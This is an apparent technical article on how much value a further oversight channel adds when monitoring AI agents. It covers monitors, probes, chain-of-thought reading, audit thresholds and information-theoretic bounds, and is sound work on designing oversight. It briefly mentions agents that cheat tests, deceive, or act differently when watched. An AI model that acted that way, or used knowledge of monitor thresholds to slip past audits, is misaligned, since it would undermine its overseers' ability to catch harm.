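# Information-theoretic limits on the value of adding another oversight channel

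## What it means for another channel to add something

An oversight channel is any source of evidence about an AI system's behavior that an overseer, the person or program in charge of the system, can act on. Overseers need such channels because AI agents, which are language models that run code, edit files and send messages, can do harm through any of these actions. A log of the agent's commands is one channel, and a second AI model that reads the log and flags suspicious activity is another. Information theory, which measures uncertainty, and decision theory, which deals with choosing well under uncertainty, both bear on how much one more channel could contribute.

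Suppose all of an agent's actions already pass through one monitor, and someone proposes adding a second. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI oversight, gives a yes-or-no criterion: a new monitor adds discrimination exactly when it separates some pair of situations that the existing monitors, pooled together, cannot distinguish. This is correct, but a monitor can meet the criterion by separating two situations that almost never arise, so measuring how much it adds requires probabilities.

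### The label, the evidence in hand and the new channel

The label $Y$ is the fact the overseer wants to know, usually 1 if an action is misbehaviour and 0 if it is harmless. The existing evidence $B$ is everything the overseer already observes, and $C$ is the new channel. All three vary from one action to the next, so each is a random variable with some probability for each value.

Several different things can serve as $C$. A text monitor is a language model that reads what the agent writes or does and returns a flag or a suspicion score. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. An explanation is an account, from the system itself or a separate tool, of why the system did what it did.

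$B$ needs the most careful definition. If the overseer receives only the first monitor's flag, then $B$ is that flag, a single yes or no per action. If the overseer also has the full log that the monitor read, then $B$ is the log, and a new channel can add far less.

### Uncertainty, and how much of it a signal removes

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, measured uncertainty by *entropy*:

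$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy is average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome is the logarithm of one over its probability. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit. A label that marks one action in 100 as harmful has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, because an overseer who always guesses "harmless" is right 99% of the time.

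Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, reaches the same formula through coding, where it gives the minimum number of binary digits a code needs, on average, to report an outcome. For a race between eight equally matched horses, the minimum is three digits. It drops to two if the favourite wins half the time, the second horse wins a quarter, and so on down to four outsiders at 1 in 64 each.

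The overseer is usually still somewhat uncertain about $Y$ after seeing $B$. The conditional entropy $H(Y|B)$ is this remaining uncertainty, averaged over the values $B$ can take. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them misbehaviour, and the first monitor flags 160 actions, of which 80 are misbehaviour. A flagged action is equally likely to be misbehaviour or not, so the overseer's uncertainty after a flag is 0.693 nats, about twelve times what it was before the monitor ran. After no flag, only 20 actions in 9,840 are bad and about 0.015 nats remain. Weighting each case by its frequency gives $H(Y|B) = 0.025$ nats, so the monitor reduces uncertainty on average even though each flag raises it.

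The size of that reduction is the *mutual information*:

$$I(Y;B) = H(Y) - H(Y|B),$$

which here comes to about 0.031 nats. The name is Robert Fano's and came later, but the quantity is Shannon's, and one of his examples shows why he did not simply count correct answers. A source sends 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise corrupts one in 100. Subtracting the errors suggests that 990 bits a second get through. The right figure is 919, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Were half the digits wrong, the crude count would still credit the line with 500 bits a second, when the receiver could do equally well by flipping a coin and dispensing with the line altogether.

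Mutual information can also be read as a measure of how far a signal moves the overseer's beliefs. For that one needs the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $Q$ when the truth follows $P$. In the example above, a flag raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to 50%, a divergence of 1.61 nats from the starting belief. The absence of a flag lowers it from 1% to 0.2%, a divergence of 0.005 nats. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is again 0.031 nats, because mutual information always equals the average divergence of the belief after the signal from the belief before it. About 85% of this monitor's information comes from the 1.6% of actions that it flags.

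The divergence is not symmetric, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) illustrates with two dice. One die is fair and the other lands only on even numbers. Rolls of 2, 4, 4, 2 and 6 make the loaded die likely but not certain, while a single 3 rules it out. The divergence of the loaded die from the fair one is $\log 2$, and the divergence of the fair die from the loaded one is infinite. An overseer who sets the probability of misbehaviour to exactly zero takes the same risk as someone who has ruled out odd numbers.

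For a channel on top of existing evidence, the quantity of interest is the *conditional mutual information*:

$$I(Y;C|B) = H(Y|B) - H(Y|B,C).$$

This is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from seeing $C$ when $B$ is already known. If $B$ shows how a coin landed and $C$ is a photocopy of $B$, the reduction is zero. It can also be larger than the reduction from seeing $C$ alone. If $B$ and $C$ are independent tosses of a fair coin and $Y$ is whether they differ, neither toss alone gives any information about $Y$, but once $B$ is known, seeing $C$ removes the full 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Something similar happens when $B$ records whether the user asked for a deletion, $C$ records whether the agent deleted anything, and misbehaviour is a mismatch between them.

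Researchers studying chain-of-thought monitoring use this quantity. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, treat the prompt as the existing evidence and the reasoning as the new channel, and ask how much information the reasoning adds about the label. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) replaces the label with the model's output and uses the information that the reasoning provides about that output beyond what the prompt already gives.

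### Adding channels up

The *chain rule* ties the pieces together:

$$I(Y;B,C) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;C|B).$$

The information both channels give about $Y$ is what $B$ provides, plus what $C$ provides to someone who already has $B$. Neither term can be negative. The second term is generally not equal to $I(Y;C)$, so adding what each channel provides alone generally gives the wrong total. The sum is too high for the photocopy and too low for the pair of coins.

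One can equally well start from $C$ and add $B$, and comparing the two orders gives the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose $C$ comes entirely from $B$, perhaps with random noise on top, and has no other connection with $Y$. (Statisticians call such a signal a garbling of $B$.) Then someone who knows $B$ learns nothing about $Y$ from $C$, so $I(Y;C|B) = 0$. Expanding the total in both orders gives

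$$I(Y;B) + 0 = I(Y;C) + I(Y;B|C),$$

and since the last term is at least zero, $I(Y;C) \le I(Y;B)$. Processing a signal cannot increase the information in it.

A second monitor that reads only the same log as the first adds no information for an overseer who has the log and can draw every conclusion it supports, however capable the monitor's model is. Real overseers cannot draw every conclusion, so a monitor that does some of the reading for them may still be very useful. The second monitor may also add a good deal of information for an overseer who receives only the first monitor's flag.

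The setup of Anwar and colleagues illustrates the dependence on $B$. They assume that the label depends only on the prompt and the final output, which is reasonable for their purpose because one can judge whether a piece of code cheats its tests by looking at the code. An overseer who has only the prompt may then learn a lot about the label from the chain of thought. If the overseer also has the output, the chain of thought adds no information about the label, even if it faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. The assumption would fail for a label such as "the model intended to deceive", which the output does not settle, and the chain of thought could then add information even for an overseer who has the output.

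### From information to decisions

Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. An overseer has to consider meaning, because missing a deleted database is worse than missing a clumsy email. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard argued that a theory of probabilities that ignores consequences cannot capture how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

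His approach requires a loss $L(y,d)$, the cost of taking decision $d$ when the truth is $y$. The decisions here might be to allow an action, block it or send it to a human reviewer. The *value of information* of a signal $S$ is then the difference between two optimal expected losses:

$$V(S) = \min_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[L(Y,d)] \;-\; \min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[L(Y,\delta(S))].$$

The first term is the loss from the best single decision the overseer can make without seeing $S$. The second is the loss from the best rule $\delta$, which picks a decision for each value of $S$. If a wrong guess about a fair coin costs a dollar, guessing without a signal costs 50 cents on average, so a signal that reveals how the coin landed is worth 50 cents.

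A second signal that reveals the same coin is worth nothing to someone who has the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that when AI advice supplements what a person already knows, the thing to measure is its *marginal value*. For an overseer with $B$ who might acquire $C$, that is

$$V(C|B) = \min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[L(Y,\delta(B))] \;-\; \min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[L(Y,\delta(B,C))] = V(B,C) - V(B).$$

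Marginal value is never negative, because an overseer who decides optimally can always ignore $C$. But both terms assume optimal use, and a person who misreads the new signal can end up worse off than without it.

### Accuracy, added information and better decisions

We can ask how accurate a proposed channel is by itself, how much it reduces uncertainty beyond $B$, and how much it improves decisions. A developer who reports that a new probe catches 90% of misbehaviour has addressed only its accuracy, and even accuracy depends on the measure used. The monitor in the example above makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions, 80 false alarms and 20 misses, so it is right 99% of the time, the same rate as a monitor that never flags anything.

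How well a channel performs alone does not determine how much it adds. Suppose the overseer sees only the first monitor's flag and must choose between two additions. One is a second monitor that flags exactly the same 160 actions as the first. The other is a narrow detector that flags only the 20 cases of misbehaviour that the first monitor missed.

| | Same 160 flags | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
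| Share of misbehaviour caught, alone | 80% | 20% |
| Information alone, $I(Y;C)$ | 0.031 nats | 0.009 nats |
| Information beyond the first flag, $I(Y;C\mid B)$ | 0 | 0.014 nats |

Anyone who tested the candidates separately would choose the duplicate. The narrow detector adds more information to the first flag than it provides alone. By itself, it leaves 80 bad actions unidentified among nearly 10,000, but combined with the first flag, it determines whether each action outside the 160 is bad.

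Added information also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose the overseer sends an action to human review whenever the chance of misbehaviour is above 10%, and all 160 flagged actions exceed that threshold. A new probe sorts them into 80 with a 70% chance of being misbehaviour and 80 with a 30% chance. The probe adds about 0.08 nats of information per flagged action, but all 160 still go to review, so it changes nothing. If the reviewers have time for only 80 actions, the same information helps them choose which to review. On average, they would catch 40 cases by choosing at random and 56 by reviewing the higher-risk group.

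Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a channel's marginal value to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards, depending on the problem. Their example of a high ratio is a very rare disease with a treatment that a doctor will start only when confident of the diagnosis. Neither the doctor's bedside observations nor an AI system's reading of the laboratory tests is enough by itself to give that confidence. Each on its own therefore leaves the patient untreated and has almost no value, which is what a trial of the AI system alone would show. Together they can make the doctor confident enough to start treatment.

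## Stating the decision and pricing the channel

A channel's marginal value is the difference between the overseer's expected loss without it and with it, so calculating it requires specifying the decision first. The overseer lists the available actions, the loss from each when the agent has misbehaved and when it hasn't, how often misbehaviour occurs, and everything already observed. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the set-up with the weather. The state is rain or no rain, and the decision is whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet carries a loss of 100, carrying an umbrella on a dry day a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes no loss. Once these losses are fixed, one can ask how much a signal such as the temperature is worth.

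### The probability above which acting pays

Any such list of losses implies a threshold. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ from leaving the umbrella at home and $50(1-p)$ from taking it, so taking it is better when $p$ is above one third. An overseer who can block an agent's action faces the same kind of choice. If a needless block has loss $f$ and a bad action that goes through has loss $m$, blocking is better when the probability $p$ that the action is bad is above $f/(f+m)$.

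An audit is slightly different, because the overseer pays for it whatever it turns up. Let an audit cost $a$ and suppose it always finds the truth in time to prevent the harm. Auditing then costs $a$, and not auditing costs $pm$ on average, so auditing pays when

$$p > \frac{a}{m}.$$

If the audit detects only a fraction $r$ of the bad actions it examines, the threshold rises to $a/(rm)$. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses similar quantities to calculate the cost of overseeing AI agents over a whole case. It assigns a unit cost to each decision left to the agent, a higher cost to each escalated decision, and a penalty to the agent's uncaught errors.

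To compute the probability $p$ from the evidence, the overseer needs the base rate of misbehaviour and the monitor's true and false positive rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends judging flagged cases to estimate false alarms and reviewing a sample of unflagged ones to estimate misses. Without that sample, the overseer knows how many bad actions the monitor caught but not how many there were, so it cannot estimate these rates.

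### A worked example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. An audit costs 1 and always finds the truth, and a missed bad action costs 50, so the overseer should audit any action whose chance of being bad is above 2%.

With no monitor, every action has a 1% chance of being bad. That is below the threshold, so the best policy is to audit nothing and accept a loss of 100 × 50 = 5,000, compared with 10,000 for auditing everything.

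Now let $B$ be the flag of a monitor that catches 80% of bad actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. It flags 80 bad actions and 495 harmless ones. A flagged action is bad 13.9% of the time and an unflagged one about 0.2%, so the overseer audits only the 575 flagged actions. The audits cost 575 and the 20 misses cost 1,000, for a total of 1,575.

The proposed channel $C$ is a second monitor that flags 70% of bad actions and 5% of harmless ones, independently of $B$ given $Y$. In other words, among bad actions, $C$ catches 70% of those that $B$ caught and 70% of those that $B$ missed, and its false alarms are equally unrelated to those of $B$. (A second monitor that tended to miss the same cases would be worth less.) The two flags sort the actions into four groups:

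| Flagged by | Bad | Harmless | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 25 | 69% |
| $B$ only | 24 | 470 | 4.9% |
| $C$ only | 14 | 470 | 2.9% |
| Neither | 6 | 8,935 | 0.07% |

All the groups except the last are above 2%. The overseer makes 1,059 audits and misses 6 bad actions, for a total of about 1,359. Subtracting this from 1,575 gives the marginal value of $C$, about 216. This margin is fairly thin because $C$ saves 700 by catching 14 more bad actions but adds 484 audits.

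If $C$ were the only monitor, the overseer would make 565 audits and miss 30 bad actions, for a loss of 2,065. This is 2,935 less than the loss with no monitor. Adding $C$ after $B$ reduces the loss by about a fourteenth of that amount.

### What perfect knowledge would be worth

The overseer can find an upper limit on the value of $C$ before knowing anything about it. With a channel that identified every bad action without error, the overseer would audit only the 100 bad actions, at a cost of 100, and miss none. This would save 1,475 of the 1,575 cost that remains with $B$: 495 from skipping the audits of harmless actions and 980 from catching the 20 bad actions that $B$ missed. This saving is the *value of perfect information* after $B$, and no probe, explanation or further monitor can be worth more to this overseer. The overseer can therefore reject a channel that costs 2,000 to run over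 these 10,000 actions without testing how good it is.

The limit also depends on what the overseer can do in response. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, study monitors that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task, so that the operator can stop it and start over. In their main example, half of all attempts would succeed without intervention, and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of the attempts that would succeed and 90% of those that would fail. If a fresh attempt never succeeds, acting on this monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, because the operator restarts some attempts that would have worked. If a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, acting on the same monitor raises the success rate by 35 points.

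Even the 35 points overstate what the monitor contributes. When a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, an operator with no monitor should restart every attempt, which already gains 30 points. The monitor is therefore worth 5 points, and by Jain and Vedam's formula for a perfect alarm, no monitor could be worth more than 10. The overseer has to calculate the losses with and without the channel using the best policy available in each case.

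### When the channel changes no decision

In the audit example, if the loss from a miss is 30 instead of 50, the threshold for auditing rises to 3.3%. With $B$ alone, the overseer still audits the 575 flagged actions, for a total loss of 575 + 600 = 1,175. With both monitors, the actions that only $C$ flagged are bad 2.9% of the time, which no longer justifies an audit, while those that only $B$ flagged are bad 4.9% of the time, which still does. The overseer therefore audits the same 575 actions, and $C$ is worth zero, although it still adds the same 0.012 nats of information about $Y$.

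The value of $C$ doesn't rise steadily with the stakes:

| Cost of a miss | Loss with $B$ | Loss with $B$ and $C$ | Value of $C$ after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 775 | 521 | 254 |
| 30 | 1,175 | 1,175 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,575 | 1,359 | 216 |
| 200 | 4,575 | 2,259 | 2,316 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 7,059 | 2,941 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

When the loss from a miss is 10, $C$ lets the overseer stop auditing actions that only $B$ flagged. When the loss is 50 or 200, $C$ leads the overseer to also audit actions that only $C$ flagged. At 1,000, an overseer with only $B$ would audit everything, and adding $C$ makes it safe to skip actions that neither monitor flagged. At 2,000, even those actions are worth auditing, so $C$ doesn't change what the overseer audits.

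Changing either of two other inputs can also reduce the value of $C$ to zero. If a miss costs 50 but audits recognise only half of the bad actions they examine, the threshold is 4%, and the actions that only $C$ flagged fall below it. If the 10,000 actions include 50 bad ones instead of 100, the actions that only $C$ flagged are bad only 1.5% of the time, below the original 2% threshold. Since base rates of misbehaviour are often uncertain by more than a factor of two, a value like 216 should come with a calculation of how far the base rate can fall before that value reaches zero.

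### Why a little information may be worth nothing

In "A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information" (1984), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, whereas the first unit of most goods is worth the most. Unless information is always useless, it must then have increasing returns over some range.

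*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem. Let $\theta$ measure how informative a signal is, with $\theta = 0$ meaning pure noise. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and signal values, and that the probability $q(c|y,\theta)$ of signal $c$ in state $y$ varies smoothly with $\theta$ near zero. It also assumes an optimal decision rule that chooses the same action $d_0$ after every signal when $\theta = 0$ and changes continuously as $\theta$ rises from zero.

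The idea behind the proof is short. A slight increase in $\theta$ makes some signals more likely and others less likely. But close to $\theta = 0$ the decision maker does nearly the same thing after all of them, so the shift has no first-order effect on the expected loss:

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[L]\right|_{\theta=0} = \sum_y p(y)\,L(y,d_0)\sum_c \frac{\partial q(c|y,0)}{\partial\theta} = 0.$$

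The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of the signals always add up to one.

With a short list of actions, each action is optimal over a whole region of beliefs, as Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. Information that moves a belief only a short way within its region therefore has no value, which is a stronger result than a zero slope.

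The audit example shows how the value of $C$ depends on its true positive rate when the cost of a miss is again 50, $B$ stays in place, and the false positive rate of $C$ is fixed at 5%. At a true positive rate of 5%, $C$ flags bad and harmless actions equally often, so its flags carry no information. As the rate rises from 5% to 48%, $C$ becomes more informative, but its value stays at zero because no group of actions crosses the 2% threshold. From 48% to 88%, each percentage point adds about 10 to its value. Above 88%, each point adds 49, because $C$ now also clears most of the actions that only $B$ flagged. A perfect true positive rate would make $C$ worth 980, of which the last 12 points account for 588.

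Chade and Schlee conclude that a buyer who pays a fixed price per unit of information will not buy a small quantity, and that demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount as the price falls. For an overseer, this means that several weak monitors are not necessarily a cheap way to start. It also means that a prototype probe whose measured value is zero may still deserve more work, if better training could plausibly make it informative enough to change decisions.

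The theorem has exceptions that matter in practice. If the overseer's belief is exactly at the threshold, any informative signal can change the decision, so even a little information has value. The theorem also doesn't apply to a detector that never raises a false alarm, however rarely it fires. Suppose a detector flags only a few of the 20 bad actions that $B$ misses and no harmless ones. Each flag justifies an audit and saves 49. Chade and Schlee give an example with this structure, in which one signal value is conclusive whenever it has positive probability, so beliefs jump instead of moving gradually.

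Radner and Stiglitz recognised that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far beliefs move on average, for example by the reduction in entropy, and lets the decision maker choose the most useful signal of each size. Returns then diminish, and the first small amount has a strictly positive marginal value. If an adversary instead chooses the least useful signal of each size, the first amount is almost always worthless. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the signal alone under which the first increment is worthless for every decision maker, whatever the losses. The designer of a channel that can convey only limited information would do better to aim for rare, strong signals than for weak signals about every action.

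### Why free evidence never hurts an ideal overseer

The value of $C$ was positive in some rows of the table and zero in others. It could not have been negative, as I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct given their evidence. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the argument back through Leonard Savage's decision theory to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

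Good's argument carries over directly to losses. Let $f(d,c)$ be the part of the expected loss of decision $d$ that arises in cases where $C$ takes the value $c$:

$$f(d,c) = \sum_y p(y,c)\,L(y,d).$$

An overseer who doesn't look at $C$ must choose one decision for all its values, and the best achievable loss is $\min_d \sum_c f(d,c)$. An overseer who looks can choose a separate decision for each value and achieves $\sum_c \min_d f(d,c)$. Take the best single decision $d^*$. For each $c$, the smallest available loss is at most $f(d^*,c)$. Adding over all values of $c$ gives

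$$\sum_c \min_d f(d,c) \;\le\; \min_d \sum_c f(d,c).$$

The two sides are equal only if some single decision is optimal for every value of $C$. $C$ was worth zero when a miss cost 30 because its flag never changed the best choice within either of the two groups that $B$ creates. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the argument to tax policy. If a government picks the best tax regime for each American state separately, total income is at least as high as under the best uniform regime, since every state could keep the uniform one.

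Ahmed and Salow set out the theorem's conditions. Looking must require no sacrifice of any kind, including time and other opportunities. It must not affect the facts that determine whether the decision succeeds, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that behaves differently because someone has added a monitor. The decision maker must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means replacing the old probability of each hypothesis with its probability given what was observed. A person who misreads the signal fails this last condition.

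Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful reasoner can lose by looking when the observation is inexact. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance reveals the direction only to within one step on either side. For 60 cents, the viewer can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd number, or a similar bet on even numbers. Before looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the viewer buys the bet on even numbers and loses. If the hand is on an even number, she buys the bet on odd numbers and also loses.

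Oddly, the viewer can't tell exactly which evidence she has received. If she knew that her glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, she could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers reject this description of what a glance provides, and Ahmed and Salow accept that the matter is unsettled. Either way, a monitor's flag is not much like the clock, because it is either present or absent. A reviewer's impression of a long chain of thought may be closer to the clock case.

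Good also considered the objection that he had justified gathering new evidence but not using evidence already in hand. He replied that the evidence in hand can be treated as a record, and consulting it as another observation. If consulting the record costs almost nothing, it is worth continuing to the end. An overseer can therefore also consider reading the unread parts of an existing log, which may cost less than $C$.

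### Common errors in pricing

The easiest mistake is to leave some of the existing oversight out of $B$. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the monitoring of coding agents inside an AI lab. A first-stage monitor covers nearly all of the traffic. A second stage filters out most of its flags and summarises the rest, people review a few tens of cases a week, and separate classifiers block some actions by the most autonomous agents. All of this belongs in $B$. Suppose that in the audit example the overseer had forgotten a blocking classifier that already stops half of the 14 bad actions that only $C$ would flag. The group would then contain 7 bad actions among about 477, or 1.5%, and auditing it would no longer be worthwhile. The true value of $C$ would be zero instead of 216.

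Nobody can write $B$ down in full when it includes a person's judgement. Guo, Wu and colleagues use the person's past decisions as a stand-in, reasoning that any information people use should show up in their decisions. They fit one model that predicts the truth from those decisions and another that also takes in the new signal, work out the best decision under each, and compare the payoffs. This method counts as new any information that the person had but failed to use. That may be appropriate when designing an explanation, but it would overstate the value of a channel that only repeats what the person has already seen.

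A channel's value also differs between overseers. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) measured how much seven features of a video, such as blurriness or a flickering face, could add to judgements about whether the video was fake. Of the seven, the flickering face could add the most to the decisions of unaided people but the least to the predictions of an AI model, which already made good use of that feature.

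Valuing $C$ alone is a related error. In the audit example, $B$ alone saves 3,425 and $C$ alone saves 2,935. These savings add up to 6,360, which is more than the total loss of 5,000. Valuing a channel alone can also understate its value, as in the rare-disease example of Amin and colleagues. By their figures, one positive result raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%.

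The 216 that $C$ saves is spread over 10,000 actions, so running $C$ has to cost less than 0.022 per action, or about 2% of the cost of an audit. The overseer can relax this limit slightly by running $C$ only on the 9,425 actions that $B$ didn't flag, since the flagged ones are audited anyway. Running costs can vary widely between channels. In *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), a probe that forecasts unauthorised actions uses about a hundred-millionth of the agent's own computing power. By the paper's figures, a language model that reads the agent's chain of thought uses a billion times as much as the probe, or roughly ten times as much as the agent itself.

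A probe that takes almost no compute to run can still create a lot of work for whoever handles its flags. Fayyazi and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flags about 10% of authorised critical actions. In one version of their system, another AI model handles the resulting approval requests and passes the unclear ones, a quarter of the total, to a person. In the audit example, a claim that $C$ saves 700 would include the 14 extra catches but leave out the 484 extra audits.

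The example also assumes that the overseer can always buy another audit for 1, but real review teams have limited time. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them. Suppose the reviewers in the example can do at most 575 audits. The best 575 candidates are the actions that $B$ flagged, because an action flagged only by $B$ is more likely to be bad than one flagged only by $C$, so adding $C$ is worth nothing. If the reviewers have time for only 81 audits, then with $B$ alone they choose at random among its 575 flagged actions and find about 11 bad ones. With $C$ as well, they can audit the 81 actions that both monitors flagged and find 56 bad ones, which makes $C$ worth about 2,240.

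## Turning conditional mutual information into a ceiling

Calculating a channel's value as in the audit example requires a full list of losses and the channel's exact error rates. An overseer who has only a rough idea of the stakes can still calculate a ceiling on that value from $I(Y;C|B)$, the information the channel adds. For one particular loss, the ceiling equals the channel's value. For other losses, it may be close to the value or far above it, and it is usually far above when misbehaviour is rare.

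### A loss for which value and information are equal

Suppose the overseer's task is to state a probability $r(y)$ for each value of the label, and the penalty is the log loss, $-\log r(y)$ for whichever $y$ turns out to be true. Someone whose actual belief is $p$ then expects a loss of

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{1}{r(y)} = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,r).$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $r = p$. The best policy is therefore to report one's actual belief, and the loss that remains is the entropy of that belief. Averaged over the evidence, the lowest achievable loss is $H(Y|B)$ without $C$ and $H(Y|B,C)$ with it, so

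$$V(C|B) = H(Y|B) - H(Y|B,C) = I(Y;C|B).$$

In the audit example, the second monitor lowers the best achievable log loss from 0.0375 to 0.0259 nats per action, so it is worth 0.0116 nats to someone who forecasts misbehaviour and is scored by log loss. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove the same identity for a learner who predicts from training data. In their setting, $C$ corresponds to the true parameters of the process that generated the data.

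Some other losses also have a ceiling proportional to the information. A more general result of Xu and Raginsky implies that, for a yes-or-no label, $C$ can reduce the squared error of a probability forecast by at most $I(Y;C|B)/2$. In the audit example, this ceiling is 0.0058 and the true reduction is 0.0029, from 0.0089 to 0.0060. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, consider an investor who uses side information to rebalance a portfolio every period. If the investor receives only a degraded version of that information, the best long-run growth rate falls by at most the mutual information lost.

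### Deriving the square-root bound

Most overseers must choose between a few actions, such as auditing and not auditing. The ceiling for such choices involves a square root and follows from three inequalities.

Let $p$ be the overseer's belief about the label after seeing $B$, and $q$ the belief after seeing $C$ as well. Let $L^*(p)$ be the lowest expected loss of any decision under belief $p$. The marginal value of $C$ is the average of $L^*(p) - L^*(q)$ over $B$ and $C$.

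Now let $d_q$ be the best decision under $q$. An overseer who hasn't seen $C$ could also take $d_q$, so $L^*(p)$ is at most the expected loss of $d_q$ under $p$. Therefore

$$L^*(p) - L^*(q) \;\le\; \sum_y \big(p(y)-q(y)\big)\,L(y,d_q) \;\le\; R\cdot TV(p,q).$$

Here $R$ is the range of the loss, the gap between the worst outcome and the best. $TV(p,q)$ is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability one must move to turn $p$ into $q$. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference between the two probabilities of misbehaviour. The second inequality holds because moving a share of probability from one value of the label to another changes the expected loss by at most $R$ times that share.

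The next step is *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result that limits the distance by the divergence, measured in nats:

$$TV(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The last step uses *Jensen's inequality*, by which an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The average of $D(q\,\|\,p)$, the divergence of the belief after $C$ from the belief before it, is exactly $I(Y;C|B)$. Putting these together gives

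$$V(C|B) \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;C|B)}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, then $R = 1$ and the bound limits the gain in accuracy. A channel that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Conversely, a gain of $\delta$ requires at least $2\delta^2/R^2$ nats, so a gain of 20 percentage points requires at least 0.08 nats. The formula takes information in nats, and entering a figure in bits gives a ceiling about 20% too high.

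### Where the bound comes from

Xu and Raginsky prove this bound for classification error and extend it to any bounded loss. Györfi and colleagues ask how much an observer loses by keeping only part of an observation, or a compressed version of it. If the full observation is $B$ and $C$ together and the observer keeps only $B$, that loss is the marginal value of $C$. Györfi and colleagues credit a short proof based on total variation and Pinsker's inequality to Or Ordentlich. They also mention an earlier bound, with a constant four times as large, from privacy work on limiting what someone could infer from released data.

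*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) uses the same approach to bound the rise in classification error when a transformation discards information. It also constructs an example showing that the bound has the right order.

Györfi and colleagues' version of the bound is convenient for deciding whether to retire a channel. If $C$ adds no more than $2\delta^2/R^2$ nats, dropping it raises the minimum expected loss by at most $\delta$, for any set of decisions and any loss function with a range of at most $R$. They also prove that dropping $C$ leaves the minimum expected loss unchanged under every loss function exactly when $Y$ and $C$ are independent given $B$, which is the same as $I(Y;C|B) = 0$. In the audit example, $C$ had positive information but no value when the loss from a miss was 30, so by this theorem it must have value under some other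 loss function.

Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, replace mutual information with families of related measures. One family uses the *Rényi divergence*, a generalisation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence with an adjustable parameter. Another uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with a mixture of both and is always finite. Both of these families give the mutual-information bound at one end of their parameter range. In the paper's numerical examples, some intermediate parameter values give a tighter ceiling.

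### Applying the ceiling to chains of thought

Anwar and colleagues use this kind of bound to study how much a monitor gains by reading a model's reasoning. With the prompt as $B$ and the chain of thought as $C$, they compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that sees the reasoning as well, and call the difference in accuracy the uplift, $\delta$. Their result is

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;C|B)}.$$

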